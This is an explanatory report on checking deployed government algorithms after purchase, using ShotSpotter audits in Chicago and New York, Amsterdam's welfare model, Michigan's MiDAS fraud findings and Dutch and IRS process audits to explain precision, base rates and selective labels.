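# How AI systems used by police, welfare agencies and the military are checked after deployment

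## What deployed performance means and why agencies are hard to check

Police forces, welfare offices and armed forces use software for work that officials once did by judgement alone. A program may compare faces in a crowd with a watchlist, score a benefit claim for signs of error, classify a bang as gunfire, or mark an object in drone footage as a possible target. Some programs use machine learning, in which developers fit a statistical model to past examples, and others apply fixed rules. Agencies buy most of them from private companies. A procurement claim is what the vendor or the agency says, at the time of purchase, about how accurate and safe the system will be and how much money it will save. Realized performance is what the system does in daily use, measured against a stated purpose.

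Often nobody measures the difference between the two. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argued in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* that deployed AI systems often do not work, and that scholars, journalists and policymakers tend to debate whether a system is ethical without first asking whether it works. Models have improved a good deal since then, but a better model does not remove the difficulty. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that developers usually build a system for a population, task or setting that differs from the buyer's, so an agency cannot rely on the vendor's figures to predict how well the system will work locally.

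### From sales claim to daily use

Performance figures can come from several stages of a system's life, and they may differ. ShotSpotter, a network of outdoor acoustic sensors that alerts police to suspected gunfire, is a useful example because New York City's use of it has produced figures at nearly every stage.

SoundThinking, the company that makes ShotSpotter, advertises 97% accuracy and a false positive rate of 0.5%. Edgeworth Economics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022* (2023), which SoundThinking commissioned, put accuracy at 97.63% for 2022, but the consultants could count an error only if a police department had reported it to the company. They checked whether departments that seldom report errors had inflated the figure, and found an effect of less than 1%. But that check compares departments with one another, so it cannot detect errors that all of them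 leave unreported. There are probably many such errors because, according to the University of Michigan (2022), SoundThinking counts an alert as a false positive only when police have evidence that the sound was something else, such as fireworks. If officers arrive and find nothing, the alert does not count as an error.

Other vendors supply less. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examined 39 fact sheets that vendors filled in for the GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments that asks AI vendors the same 23 questions. In 21 of them, the vendor gave no performance results. Others gave a score without describing the test data, as in "90% response accuracy based on internal testing".

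When New York's police department renewed its ShotSpotter contract in 2021, it set a target for the system to detect 90% of outdoor gunfire in the covered areas and locate it to within 25 metres. According to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight* (2024), the department measures this by dividing the number of alerts by the number of alerts plus the shootings that the system missed or wrongly dismissed. The formula does not separate false alarms from correct alerts, so each false alarm adds one to both the top and the bottom of the fraction and raises the score. With 90 alerts and 20 missed shootings, the score is 82%. Adding 100 alerts for car backfires raises it to 90%. In its reply to the audit, SoundThinking (2024) cited the 90% target as evidence that the product is accurate.

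At installation, the buyer can run an acceptance test, which the system must pass before the buyer takes delivery or pays. If the test takes place under local conditions, it measures local performance. Those conditions can affect accuracy. The company told New York's auditors, for example, that noise and dense building in Harlem had caused its sensors to miss gunfire. The installer may also have to choose a threshold, the score above which the system raises a flag. When Amsterdam piloted a welfare model in 2023, the city sent an application to an investigator if it scored above 0.56, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. A lower threshold catches more true cases but also flags more people wrongly, so the same model can have different accuracy figures at different thresholds.

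The last figure comes from daily use in New York, where officers in June 2023 confirmed shootings in 13% of the ShotSpotter alerts they answered. For most of the rest, they could not establish what had happened. The 97%, 90% and 13% figures can all be correct because each divides a different count by a different total.

### Precision, recall and the base rate

Suppose an agency screens 100,000 people for something that is true of 1,000 of them, such as receiving a benefit they aren't entitled to. The base rate, which is the share of people screened who are true cases, is then 1%. Suppose also that the system has a recall of 80%, meaning it flags 80% of the true cases, and a false positive rate of 5%, meaning it flags 5% of everyone else.

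| | True cases | Nothing wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 4,950 | 5,750 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 94,050 | 94,250 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

The system is right about 94,850 people, so it is about 95% accurate. Its precision, the share of flags that turn out to be right, is 800 out of 5,750, or 14%. The other 86% of the people it flags have done nothing wrong. Accuracy is a poor measure here because a system that never flagged anybody would be 99% accurate on the same population, but a vendor could truthfully advertise the 95%.

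If b is the base rate, r the recall and f the false positive rate, then precision equals rb / (rb + f(1 − b)). When b is small, f(1 − b) is much larger than rb, because the system wrongly flags a few per cent of a far larger group of innocent people. At a base rate of 10%, the same system would produce 8,000 correct flags and 4,500 wrong ones, a precision of 64%. To reach a precision of 50% at a base rate of 1%, the developers would have to cut the false positive rate from 5% to about 0.8%.

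This happened to police in Cardiff in 2017, when they scanned the faces of about 170,000 football fans for people on a watchlist. According to Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms*, the software flagged 2,470 people and was wrong about 2,297 of them, which was 93% of those flagged but only about 1.4% of the crowd. With the same error rates, a much smaller share of matches would be wrong in a short list of suspects, where the person sought is more likely to be present.

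People also use "false positives" for several fractions with different denominators, so a reader needs to know the denominator to interpret a figure. One table of results for the first version of Amsterdam's welfare model gives three such fractions for applicants without Dutch citizenship. The false positive rate was 44%, 33% of the flagged applicants were wrongly flagged, and the wrongly flagged made up 18% of all applicants in the group. The city chose to judge fairness by the last fraction. SoundThinking's 0.5% seems to be a share of alerts sent to police, which would make it a measure of precision, not a false positive rate in the sense used above.

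### Ground truth and selective labels

The table above can be filled in only if someone knows who the 1,000 true cases are. Ground truth is the best available record of what was really the case, and for much government work that record is poor. An arrest record shows whom the police arrested, which is a rough guide to who committed an offence. A street with no shell casings and no witnesses may still have been the scene of a shooting, so the 13% in New York is a minimum for ShotSpotter's precision. Amsterdam trained its model on past investigations in which staff had judged whether an application was "investigation worthy", and the city admitted that this judgement was open to interpretation. A model that agreed with those labels every time would have reproduced the caseworkers' opinions, including their errors.

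A more stubborn problem is that agencies learn outcomes only for the cases they choose to pursue. Statisticians call this selective labels, after a 2017 paper by Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, gives the example of a lender, which learns whether applicants repay only if it approves their loans. If it refuses an applicant whom a system would have approved, nobody can say whether the system was right. Child protection agencies have the same problem with hotline calls. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) notes that an agency observes what became of a child only when a worker has screened the call in. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), medical researchers have known the problem since the 1980s as verification bias, which arises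 when only some patients receive the definitive test.

In the worked example, an agency that investigates only the people the system flags will find 800 true cases and 4,950 mistakes. It can calculate precision but not recall, because the 200 people the system missed are among the 94,250 the agency did not investigate. If the system had missed 2,000 people instead of 200, recall would be 29%, and the agency's records would look the same.

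One remedy is to investigate a random sample of people the system did not flag. In the example, only about one in 470 unflagged people is a true case, so 1,000 investigations would find roughly two. That is too few for a reliable estimate, and the other 998 or so people would go through an inquiry for nothing.

A randomised comparison solves part of the problem, as Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues showed in the work on which D'Amour comments. Suppose that a lender randomly gives some loan officers an AI recommendation and others none. Because the assignment is random, both groups see about the same proportion of applicants who would repay. If the officers with AI approve more of these applicants, they must have wrongly refused correspondingly fewer, even though nobody observes whether refused applicants would have repaid. The lender can therefore measure the difference between officers with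 and without the tool. For a system that would decide alone, the method gives only an upper and a lower limit, and these move further apart as the system approves more of the applicants whom people refused.

Selective labels can also distort a system before anyone uses it. More than half of the cases in Amsterdam's training data were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas the city's ordinary process flagged only around 7% of people on welfare. Lighthouse Reports thought this mismatch helped explain why the model flagged too many people in its pilot.

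### Four questions about a working system

Precision and recall measure only whether a system's output is correct. Liu and colleagues distinguish between the prediction, the decision a member of staff then makes, and the outcome for the people concerned. They also consider cost. That gives four questions: whether the output is correct, whether staff use it well, whether results improve, and whether the improvement is worth the money and the harm.

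A good answer to one of these questions does not guarantee a good answer to the next. In a large pilot that Liu and colleagues describe, researchers randomly gave some caseworkers a tool that recommended the best employment programme for each jobseeker, and the caseworkers largely ignored it. A study of Wisconsin's system for predicting which pupils will drop out of school suggested that it had little or no effect on their success. Prediction can still help. At Georgia State University, an advising programme that used student data raised graduation rates by seven percentage points in a six-year randomised trial, though the trial tested the advice and the data together.

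Whether a system improves results also depends on what it is compared with. Without it, an agency might apply a fixed list of priorities or leave the decision to staff, and those methods make errors too. Much of the public argument about these systems comes from people answering different questions. New York's police department rejects the share of alerts confirmed as shootings as a measure of ShotSpotter because, it says, the alerts get officers to a scene faster. That is a claim about results, while the auditors' 13% measures whether the alerts are correct, so both could be true.

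The burden a system imposes is the hardest to determine, because much of it falls on people outside the agency. Investigators in Amsterdam can ask a flagged applicant for bank statements, call the person in for a meeting or visit the home. The distress this causes people who have done nothing wrong does not appear in the city's budget. The fact sheets that Kuehnert and colleagues read tend to describe benefits to the agency instead. One vendor, asked about performance, cited a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time".

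### Why agencies are closed

An outsider needs records to answer any of the four questions, but may be unable to get them for several reasons.

Secrecy law covers much of what armed forces and intelligence services do, and some police methods. It can block scrutiny by official watchdogs as well as the public. In the United States, for example, a provision of the U.S. Code allows the Treasury Secretary to forbid the department's inspector general from carrying out an audit or issuing a subpoena that would involve certain sensitive information.

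Vendors' trade secrets are a separate barrier, and they often keep information from the agency itself. ShotSpotter's maker does not tell New York's police exactly where its sensors are. In an earlier study that Kuehnert and colleagues cite, Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman sent records requests to 42 US agencies and found that the agencies consistently lacked basic information about their own systems, such as the data developers had used for training. Such agencies cannot release this information even if their officials are willing. The vendors Kuehnert and colleagues interviewed worried about what competitors would learn from a public document.

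The privacy law that protects people's records also makes it hard for outsiders to check how a system treats those people. Amsterdam was unusually open and gave Lighthouse Reports its code and documentation, but European data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records. The reporters designed tests for the city to run and had to trust the totals it sent back. When the city re-ran parts of its analysis, it could not fully reproduce its earlier results.

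Sometimes an agency has no performance records to hand over. New York's police did not track how much time officers spent on alerts that came to nothing. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) found that the Dutch office that manages identity data could not independently verify that its algorithm judged the quality of passport photographs correctly. The office had outsourced the work without agreeing who was responsible for what. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its welfare model singled out vulnerable groups.

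Many of these gaps begin when an agency acquires a system. *AI Procurement Checklists* (2024) lists ways a system can escape scrutiny at that stage: the price is too low for procurement rules to apply, a supplier adds an AI component to a contract that did not mention AI, the agency builds the tool itself, or officials do not know that a checklist exists. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of algorithms at a public employment agency, recommends that buyers insist on documentation and operational data before deployment. A buyer who signs a contract without requiring these has little leverage afterwards.

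### Who can look inside

Official watchdogs have the strongest powers. Inspectors general, who work within US federal departments but report on them, have a right under the U.S. Code to all of a department's records on its programmes. They can subpoena documents from outsiders, including vendors, but may not publish information that other laws keep secret.

Audit offices are separate from the agencies they examine. The U.S. Code's *Availability of information and inspection of records* lets the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, inspect agency records, sue an agency that withholds them and subpoena private companies. The GAO cannot sue or subpoena over activities that the President has designated as foreign intelligence. The *National Audit Act 1983* gives Britain's National Audit Office a right of access to the documents it reasonably requires.

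The General Data Protection Regulation, in its section on *Competence, tasks and powers*, lets data protection regulators in Europe demand any information they need from an agency or its supplier, see all the personal data, and enter premises to examine equipment. For police systems, a separate EU directive requires only that regulators have access to the personal data and the information they need, in its chapter on *Independent supervisory authorities*. Neither law covers national security, and regulators mainly check whether an agency handles personal data lawfully, not whether its system works.

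Courts can order the parties to a case to produce evidence, including source code, but only once somebody has sued or been charged. Journalists and academic researchers can compel very little. Their public-records requests have legal force, but much of the relevant material is exempt. Otherwise they depend on leaks, published data, or an agency that agrees to cooperate, as Amsterdam did.

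## Audits that measured results

An outcome audit is an official audit that measures a system's results in real cases. Auditors match the system's alerts or flags to records of what officials found when they followed them up. This is simple when both sets of records use the same case numbers. Otherwise, auditors must match entries by time and place, or by hand, and any alert they cannot match has no known outcome. Officials have done such audits of gunshot detectors in Chicago and New York and of benefit fraud accusations in Michigan.

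### Chicago's 50,176 alerts

In Chicago, an emergency dispatcher opened a record with its own event number for each ShotSpotter alert and sent officers to the location. The officers then reported a disposition, a code for what they found, and the dispatcher entered it under the same number. The Chicago Office of Inspector General used these records in *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) to follow every alert between January 2020 and May 2021.

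| What the records show | Alerts |
|---|---|
| Alerts that officers answered | 50,176 |
| No disposition on record | 8,346 |
| Disposition on record | 41,830 |
| of which a gun-related crime | 4,556 |
| of which another crime | 948 |
| of which no crime | 36,326 |

The inspector general reported that 9.1% of responses produced evidence of a gun crime, dividing 4,556 by all 50,176 alerts. The share rises to 10.9% if only the 41,830 alerts with a recorded outcome are counted, a total the audit gives separately. The lower figure treats alerts with no recorded outcome as ones where officers found nothing. The data also contain 8,379 alerts marked as duplicates, almost the same number as those with no recorded outcome. The inspector general does not connect the two groups, but if they are largely the same records, 10.9% is the fairer result.

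Some of the office's other choices raise the figure, and others may lower it. It counted every homicide as a gun crime, though about a tenth of Chicago's homicides in 2020 were not shootings. It also counted illegal possession of a handgun, which officers can discover even if no one has fired a shot. But the codes reflect the immediate response, so they may leave out evidence that turned up later. The most common code by far, on 29,480 alerts, was "other police service", which does not indicate whether there had been gunfire.

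The auditors also tried to find out how often an alert led officers to stop somebody. Police must write the event number on the report of each stop. In about 80% of the cases that matched, they had written only the last five of its ten digits, so the auditors had to reconstruct the rest. They linked 1,056 alerts, or 2.1%, to at least one stop. Officers stopped 1,740 people in those cases and recovered a gun in 152 of them. Another 1,366 reports mentioned ShotSpotter but carried a number that matched no alert. The auditors read 72 of these and found 10 in which officers had cited the general frequency of alerts in the neighbourhood as a reason for a stop or search. So alerts may affect people who were nowhere near them, and counting stops per alert leaves those people out.

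The inspector general concluded that the available data did not clearly show the system's value to the police, and made no recommendations. The records were too poor to support a firmer conclusion either way.

These audits also covered only what happened after an alert. For gunfire that produced no alert, the best evidence comes from reporters. Chicago's contract required ShotSpotter to detect at least 90% of outdoor gunfire, excluding silenced and very small-calibre weapons. Type Investigations (2024), with the newspaper South Side Weekly, compared the city's public list of alerts with its list of gun crimes from January 2023 to August 2024. The reporters left out shootings indoors or inside vehicles and counted a shooting as detected if there was any alert within half a mile and one hour of it. This test was generous, because an unrelated alert nearby could count as a detection. Even so,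 the detection rate averaged about 78% and did not reach 90% in any month. It was 70% for shootings in which someone was hit.

SoundThinking's lawyer replied that the reporters had used selective data, and that the police had never found the company in breach even though the city had a financial reason to. Both the 78% figure and the absence of breach findings could be accurate, depending on how the parties to a contract calculate detection. New York's contract is the clearest example.

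### How New York scored the vendor

Under the formula in New York's 2021 renewal, every false alarm lifts the vendor's score towards the 90% target:

score = alerts / (alerts + missed shootings + shootings wrongly dismissed)

A wrongly dismissed shooting is one that the sensors picked up but the software or a SoundThinking reviewer classified as another noise. The New York City Comptroller, whose office audits city agencies, published monthly figures for Manhattan in 2022 that show how much difference these errors can make.

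| Manhattan, January 2022 | Alerts | Missed | Wrongly dismissed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 102 | 18 | 2 | 84% |
| With 102 extra false alarms | 204 | 18 | 2 | 91% |

In the second row, the sensors detect no additional shootings and the police make 102 more wasted trips, but the vendor passes. It would have passed with only 78 extra false alarms, because 180 divided by 200 is 90%.

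The formula is also flawed because it counts a missed shooting against the vendor only if police confirmed the shooting, but counts alerts in the vendor's favour without any confirmation. A consistent formula would include only the alerts that officers confirmed. The auditors did not publish that number for Manhattan, but in the months they sampled across the city, officers never confirmed more than 20% of alerts. If officers confirmed a fifth of Manhattan's 102 alerts, the system caught about 20 confirmed shootings and missed 20, a recall of about 50%. The true recall could be higher or lower, because some gunfire leaves no evidence, whether or not the sensors detect it.

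The same arithmetic would reconcile the figures from Chicago, which had more than 70,000 alerts and roughly 1,200 missed shootings over the 20 months the reporters studied. New York's formula would give Chicago a score of 98%.

ShotSpotter missed the target in Manhattan in 8 of the 12 months of 2022 and met it in the other boroughs. Missing it in two months of a quarter entitled the police to a credit of two weeks' fees for that borough, and the auditors confirmed that the police had deducted this credit for the second and third quarters. They found that the police had generally overseen the contract properly, so the problem was what the contract required them to measure.

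### What the New York auditors measured instead

The police already had most of the data for a better measure. The department's Operations Division recorded in a spreadsheet of alerts whether officers had confirmed a shooting. Confirmation could come from a weapon, shell casings, video, a victim, an eyewitness, an arrest or a 911 call. The department did not calculate or publish the share of alerts that officers confirmed, so the auditors did.

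The accuracy figure was 20% in July 2022, 17% in September 2022, and between 8% and 13% in the first six months of 2023. During those six months, the contract score rose above 90% in all five boroughs. Because the figures come from different seasons, they do not prove that the vendor was trading accuracy for volume, but a manager who watched only the contract score would have thought the system was improving.

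The auditors picked the months by judgement rather than at random, and chose July 2022 because its contract score was the lowest. Brooklyn Defender Services, which represents people accused of crimes, later obtained the whole spreadsheet through a public-records request. It covers 75,266 alerts from March 2015 to August 2024. Officers confirmed 16.57% of them, so the auditors' months were not unusual.

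For June 2023, the auditors also estimated how much time officers spent on the incidents. The spreadsheet recorded when officers arrived but not when they finished, so the auditors matched it by hand with a public dataset of calls for service, which has a closing time for each incident.

| Result of the alert, June 2023 | Alerts | Average time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed as a shooting | 122 | not published | not published |
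| Unfounded, such as firecrackers | 47 | 20 minutes | 15.7 hours |
| Unconfirmed | 771 | 32 minutes | 411.2 hours |

The 818 alerts in the last two rows took 426.9 hours, or about 36 twelve-hour shifts if one officer answered each alert and twice that if two did. The estimate is rough because the closing time is when officers report a result to the dispatcher, and they may have left earlier or stayed later. The police also pointed out that the department pays no overtime for the alerts because officers already on patrol answer them. The auditors replied that answering alerts still takes time from officers' other work.

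The police defended ShotSpotter mainly on speed. Auditors found that officers arrived 3 minutes 50 seconds after a ShotSpotter alert, 1 minute 38 seconds sooner than the 5 minutes 28 seconds they took after a 911 call about outdoor gunfire, based on 723 such calls in June 2023. Public data had seemed to show a gain of about five minutes because the comparison used all "critical" 911 calls, a category that includes burglaries and robberies.

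The department objected that this ignores the time people take to pick up the phone. The objection is fair, and the auditors' data allow a rough check. Including the 43 seconds ShotSpotter took on average to turn a sound into an alert, officers arrived about 4 minutes 33 seconds after the shot. That is 55 seconds less than the time from a 911 call to their arrival, so the full gain is 55 seconds plus however long the caller waited. For the gain to reach five minutes, the average caller would have to wait more than four minutes before dialling. Some people do wait that long, but the department had no evidence that this was typical. Controlled comparisons are needed to determine whether a gain of this size changes what happens to victims or suspects.

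### Whether an unconfirmed alert is a false one

The police department and SoundThinking both reject the confirmed share as a measure of accuracy. The department objects that its spreadsheet records only what officers found at the scene, and that detectives may confirm a shooting later. The department does not track those later findings, so nobody can tell how many there are.

Tom Chittum of SoundThinking, the vendor, argues in *ShotSpotter Fires Back* that real gunfire may leave nothing to find because most shots hit nobody, witnesses leave, some gunmen pick up their casings, and revolvers, which make up about 10% of the guns that Boston's police seize, do not eject any. SoundThinking's *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* even argues that an alert is itself evidence of gunfire, because it comes with a recording, a time and a location. That argument is circular as a defence of accuracy,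 because if the alert proves the shooting, no alert could ever be wrong.

The system's precision in June 2023 was 13% if none of that month's 771 unconfirmed alerts was gunfire, and 95% if all of them were. The share of alerts that led to no confirmed shooting, 87%, is therefore not a false-alarm rate. Brad Lander, then the Comptroller, treated it as one in a later press release from his office, when he spoke of "false positives" sending officers out nearly 87% of the time.

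But the vendor's advertised rate of 0.5% also looks too low. Officers positively identified 47 alerts, 5% of the month's total, as something other than gunfire. That is ten times the advertised rate, even without counting unconfirmed alerts. June may be worse than average because of fireworks, but Brooklyn Defender Services cites an analysis by the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts that traced 16% of Boston's alerts to fireworks, balloons, backfiring vehicles and similar sounds.

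Brooklyn Defender Services also found that alerts in New York rise by 200% to 250% around July 4 and by 175% to 375% around New Year's Eve, and that officers confirm a smaller share of them around both holidays. Fireworks are the obvious explanation, and would mean that many of the extra alerts are false, but some people also celebrate by firing guns into the air, which rarely leaves a victim or a witness. The pattern is good evidence that the system and its reviewers have trouble with fireworks, but little evidence of how accurate they are on ordinary nights.

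The same organisation argues that careless police searches cannot explain the low confirmation rates, because the rates are low in city after city. This is a persuasive argument against one of the vendor's explanations, but not against the others, because if gunfire usually leaves little evidence, confirmation rates will be low everywhere.

The police could test the vendor's reply more rigorously with data they already receive, since each alert includes the number of rounds fired. A single shot may well leave no evidence, but ten rounds from a pistol leave ten casings, and the shooter is less likely to collect them all. If the unconfirmed alerts are mostly real gunfire, officers should confirm a much larger share of many-round alerts than of single-round alerts.

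The number of real shootings that police would not otherwise have heard about may matter more to a city deciding whether to pay for ShotSpotter. People called 911 about 89 of the 122 confirmed shootings in June 2023. ShotSpotter alone reported the other 33, about one for every 28 alerts.

The evidence from Chicago conflicts. SoundThinking calculated that between January 2020 and May 2021 its system alerted police to over 800 more gunshot victims than 911 callers did. Type Investigations obtained police records listing 498 victims whom officers had helped after an alert between December 2020 and May 2024, and in all but 30 of those cases someone had also called 911. The periods overlap only in part, and the first figure counts people who were shot while the second counts people officers aided, but these differences seem unlikely to explain such a wide gap. In its reply, the company did not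 publish the matching behind its figure, while the police records at least count individual cases.

### What the cities did next

Neither audit decided whether a contract continued. Chicago signed a three-year, $33 million agreement for ShotSpotter in 2018. In December 2020, eight months before the inspector general published anything, the city extended it to August 2023. Mayor Brandon Johnson, who had campaigned on cancelling ShotSpotter, announced in February 2024 that the city would drop it, then paid a premium to keep it running through the Democratic National Convention that summer. In *Mayor Brandon Johnson Announces Request for Information (RFI) to Gather Recommendations* (2024), the Chicago Mayor's Office set the shutdown for September 22 and invited ideas for other technology. According to Type Investigations, the city wanted a system that could detect incidents with 95% accuracy.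 Vendors can meet a bare accuracy target in several ways.

Two years later Chicago had no replacement for ShotSpotter. In November 2026 voters supported bringing back gunshot detection (CBS Chicago, *Chicago voters back return of gunshot detection technology*). On November 18 the city council gave the chief procurement officer 30 days to award a contract or explain the delay (FOX 32 Chicago, *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement*, 2026).

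In New York, the Comptroller recommended in June 2024 that the police not renew the contract without a more thorough evaluation. The police refused, saying it was not feasible to evaluate the system before the renewal was due, almost six months later. The department also told the auditors that it was open to a better performance standard but that nobody had proposed one. It would not commit to publishing the data, saying that people unfamiliar with them might misread them.

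The Comptroller then sent the renewal back for procedural reasons, not because of the audit, since the office's power to register city contracts covers only procedure. The New York City Comptroller's *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* (2025) cites missing legal approvals and an extra one-year extension that procurement rules did not allow. Less than two weeks later, SoundThinking (2025) announced a three-year renewal worth about $21.8 million.

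The system is still in use. The NYPD's current policy, *ShotSpotter* (2026), has a section on internal audit and oversight that covers who may look at the data and what happens to officers who misuse them. It does not require checks on whether the alerts are right. The final version dropped a sentence saying that ShotSpotter does not use artificial intelligence or machine learning, after public comments on how loosely people define those terms.

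Phoenix renewed a gunshot detection contract on weaker evidence. In December 2026, the city voted to spend up to $6.1 million over five years on another company's sensors. Buchanan (2026) reports in *Phoenix renews $6M contract for controversial gunshot detection tech* that the police relied on an internal evaluation, which found that response times in the covered areas had fallen from 18 minutes to 12. Axios asked for the department's recent evaluations but had not received them when it published the story.

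### Michigan's fraud findings

Between late 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment system, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), compared claims with other records and accused people of fraud without staff reviewing the findings. Bridge Michigan reports that the state had designed the system to operate without human oversight and that many people had to pay restitution.

The rule that caused most of the harm was simple arithmetic and used no machine learning. Employers reported wages quarterly, while claimants reported them weekly, so the agency spread each quarter's wages evenly over its weeks. Suppose a worker earns $5,200 in the first four weeks of a quarter, loses the job, and claims benefits for the other nine weeks, correctly reporting no income. Spread over thirteen weeks, the wages come to $400 a week, so the worker appears to have hidden $400 in each of the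 nine weeks. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice.

Published error rates for MiDAS have different denominators. In February 2016 the state's auditor reported that only 8% of appeals had ended with the fraud finding upheld, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), which turned this into an error rate of 92%. But this rate is based only on people who appealed, and those with a good case were probably more likely to do so. In April 2016 the auditor added that in 2014 the agency had not properly notified the people it accused, so many of them could not appeal in time. The appeal results therefore don't cover people who never learned that they could appeal.

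The more famous figure, 93%, comes from the state's own review of its decisions. *State review* (Michigan Public, 2016) reported that MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases of fraud and was wrong in 93% of the cases the state had reviewed. Open Minds reported that at least 20,000 people were wrongly accused, which implies that the state had reviewed about 22,000 cases, or two-fifths of the total.

The state then turned to another 28,000 cases. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2017) reported that by May 2017 reviewers had finished 14,454 of these and overturned 6,872 (47.5%). If the two batches do not overlap, roughly 27,000 of 36,000 findings were wrong, or about three-quarters. Bridge Michigan later put the number of people with valid claims at 40,000, which would be about the same proportion of the 53,633. Three-quarters is therefore a better estimate of the whole system's error rate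 than 93%, though it is still very high for a program that accused people of a crime.

As in the dispute over gunshot alerts, missing evidence makes these numbers less certain. In 72% of the 6,872 reversals, the finding had relied on averaged wages. Reviewers overturned such findings unless the employer supplied a week-by-week breakdown, and the agency complained that employers often did not. Some of the people cleared may therefore have hidden income. But an agency that accuses someone of fraud should carry the burden of proof, so a finding it cannot support is wrong. This differs from a gunshot alert, which may have been a good reason to send officers even if they cannot confirm it.

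The reviews also covered only people whom MiDAS had accused, so they measured its precision but could not show how much fraud it missed.

Michigan's unemployment agency stopped issuing automatic fraud findings in August 2015, before any of these reviews. By August 2017 it was refunding more than $20.8 million, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The state also agreed to broad reforms of the system that year.

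Claimants also sued, arguing in Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency that the state had taken their money without due process, meaning fair notice and a chance to respond. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that they could seek damages, and in October the state agreed to settle the class action for $20 million.

Deloitte won a $78 million contract to replace the old system, and Bridge Michigan reported that the new one would take two years to put into operation. In December 2023, more than eight years after the automatic findings stopped, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues* (2023) still listed the old system as due for replacement.

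## Audits of procedures, and agencies' own inventories

New York's auditors found that officers confirmed few ShotSpotter alerts, but the auditors were generally satisfied with how the police had overseen the contract, which is a matter of procedure. A process audit looks only at procedure, checking whether required documents, reviews and controls exist. The auditor starts from a list of requirements, which may come from a law, a government memorandum or the auditor's own framework, and asks the agency for proof that it has met each one. An agency might have to show, for example, that it tested a system before using it and that it knows which staff can change the data.

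Auditors can check procedures even when nobody knows how individual cases turned out, which is probably why process audits of government AI are more common than outcome audits. But passing a process audit is weak evidence that a system is accurate, and an agency with a very accurate system could fail because it kept a poor list of user accounts. In the worked example earlier, 86% of the people the system flagged had done nothing wrong. An agency could still pass with that system by testing it, filing the result and naming a responsible official, unless the requirements set a minimum precision.

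A failed audit can be more informative than a passed one. If an agency has no record of any test, neither it nor anyone else can support a claim about how well its system works.

### Nine Dutch algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit had to write its own audit requirements for algorithms because the Dutch government had no common set. It drew up a framework in 2021 in consultation with government organisations, and in 2022 used it to audit nine algorithms in use, each at a different organisation. The Court chose algorithms that had a large effect on citizens and businesses or carried a high risk of irresponsible use, and it included both simple and complex ones.

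| Organisation | What the algorithm does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Driver testing office | Decides whether a person is medically fit to drive | Met all requirements |
| Judicial collection agency | Matches traffic fines to number plates | Met all requirements |
| Benefits Intelligence Agency | Checks benefit payments | Met all requirements |
| Police | Forecasts where and when incidents are likely | Failed on several counts, including no check for bias |
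| Migration directorate | Checks whether a foreign national is already registered | Failed on several counts, including no agreement with the supplier on responsibilities |
| National Office for Identity Data | Judges the quality of passport photographs | Failed on several counts, including no way to verify the results |
| Netherlands Enterprise Agency | Helps decide on Covid-19 support for businesses | Weak IT controls |
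| Tax administration's benefits department | Helps award housing benefit | Weak IT controls |
| Social Insurance Bank | Assesses state pension applications | Weak IT controls |

Since the Court looked for risky algorithms, six failures out of nine does not mean that two-thirds of all Dutch government algorithms would fail.

Some reasons for failing an audit reveal more about performance than others. Weak IT controls could let someone corrupt the data behind a housing benefit decision, but they are no evidence that the tax administration has miscalculated anybody's benefit. The identity office's inability to check its photograph algorithm bears more directly on accuracy. The police had not checked whether their forecasts were biased. Passing is also limited evidence of performance. The Court's summary, for example, gives no figure for how many drivers the testing office's system wrongly judged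 fit or unfit.

The minister responsible for digital government promised to work with the organisations on the shortcomings. The police and the migration service were less receptive, and the Netherlands Court of Audit called their responses particularly worrying. The court also warned against simply switching algorithms off. When the Social Insurance Bank stopped using an algorithm that assessed applications for personal care budgets, staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

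### Missing test records in US agencies

In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management rules for US federal agencies, told them to identify their "high-impact" AI. A system is high-impact if its output is a main basis for decisions or actions that have legal force or significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it for harm, train the staff who use it and offer a way to appeal. They had to stop using any system that did not comply by April 3, 2026.

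The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) still fell short of the requirements in September 2026. *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026) reports that the Treasury's inspector general for tax matters found testing documents for only one of five AI uses. IRS staff told the auditors in interviews that they had checked the quality of the data for these uses, and managers admitted that they had not made it a priority to document the checks. The staff may well have done the checks, but without records, outsiders cannot confirm this and the next team to run the model cannot repeat them.

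The IRS agreed to standardise the checks and said it would complete the impact assessments for its deployed high-impact systems by November 2026, seven months after OMB's deadline. Even a full set of these records would mainly show whether the data suited the model, not how often the model was right. In June the same inspector general addressed accuracy more directly, telling the IRS to develop a way to gauge the accuracy of the chat applications it uses in tax collection, according to *IRS Should Analyze Chatbot Applications, TIGTA Says* (Glover, 2026).

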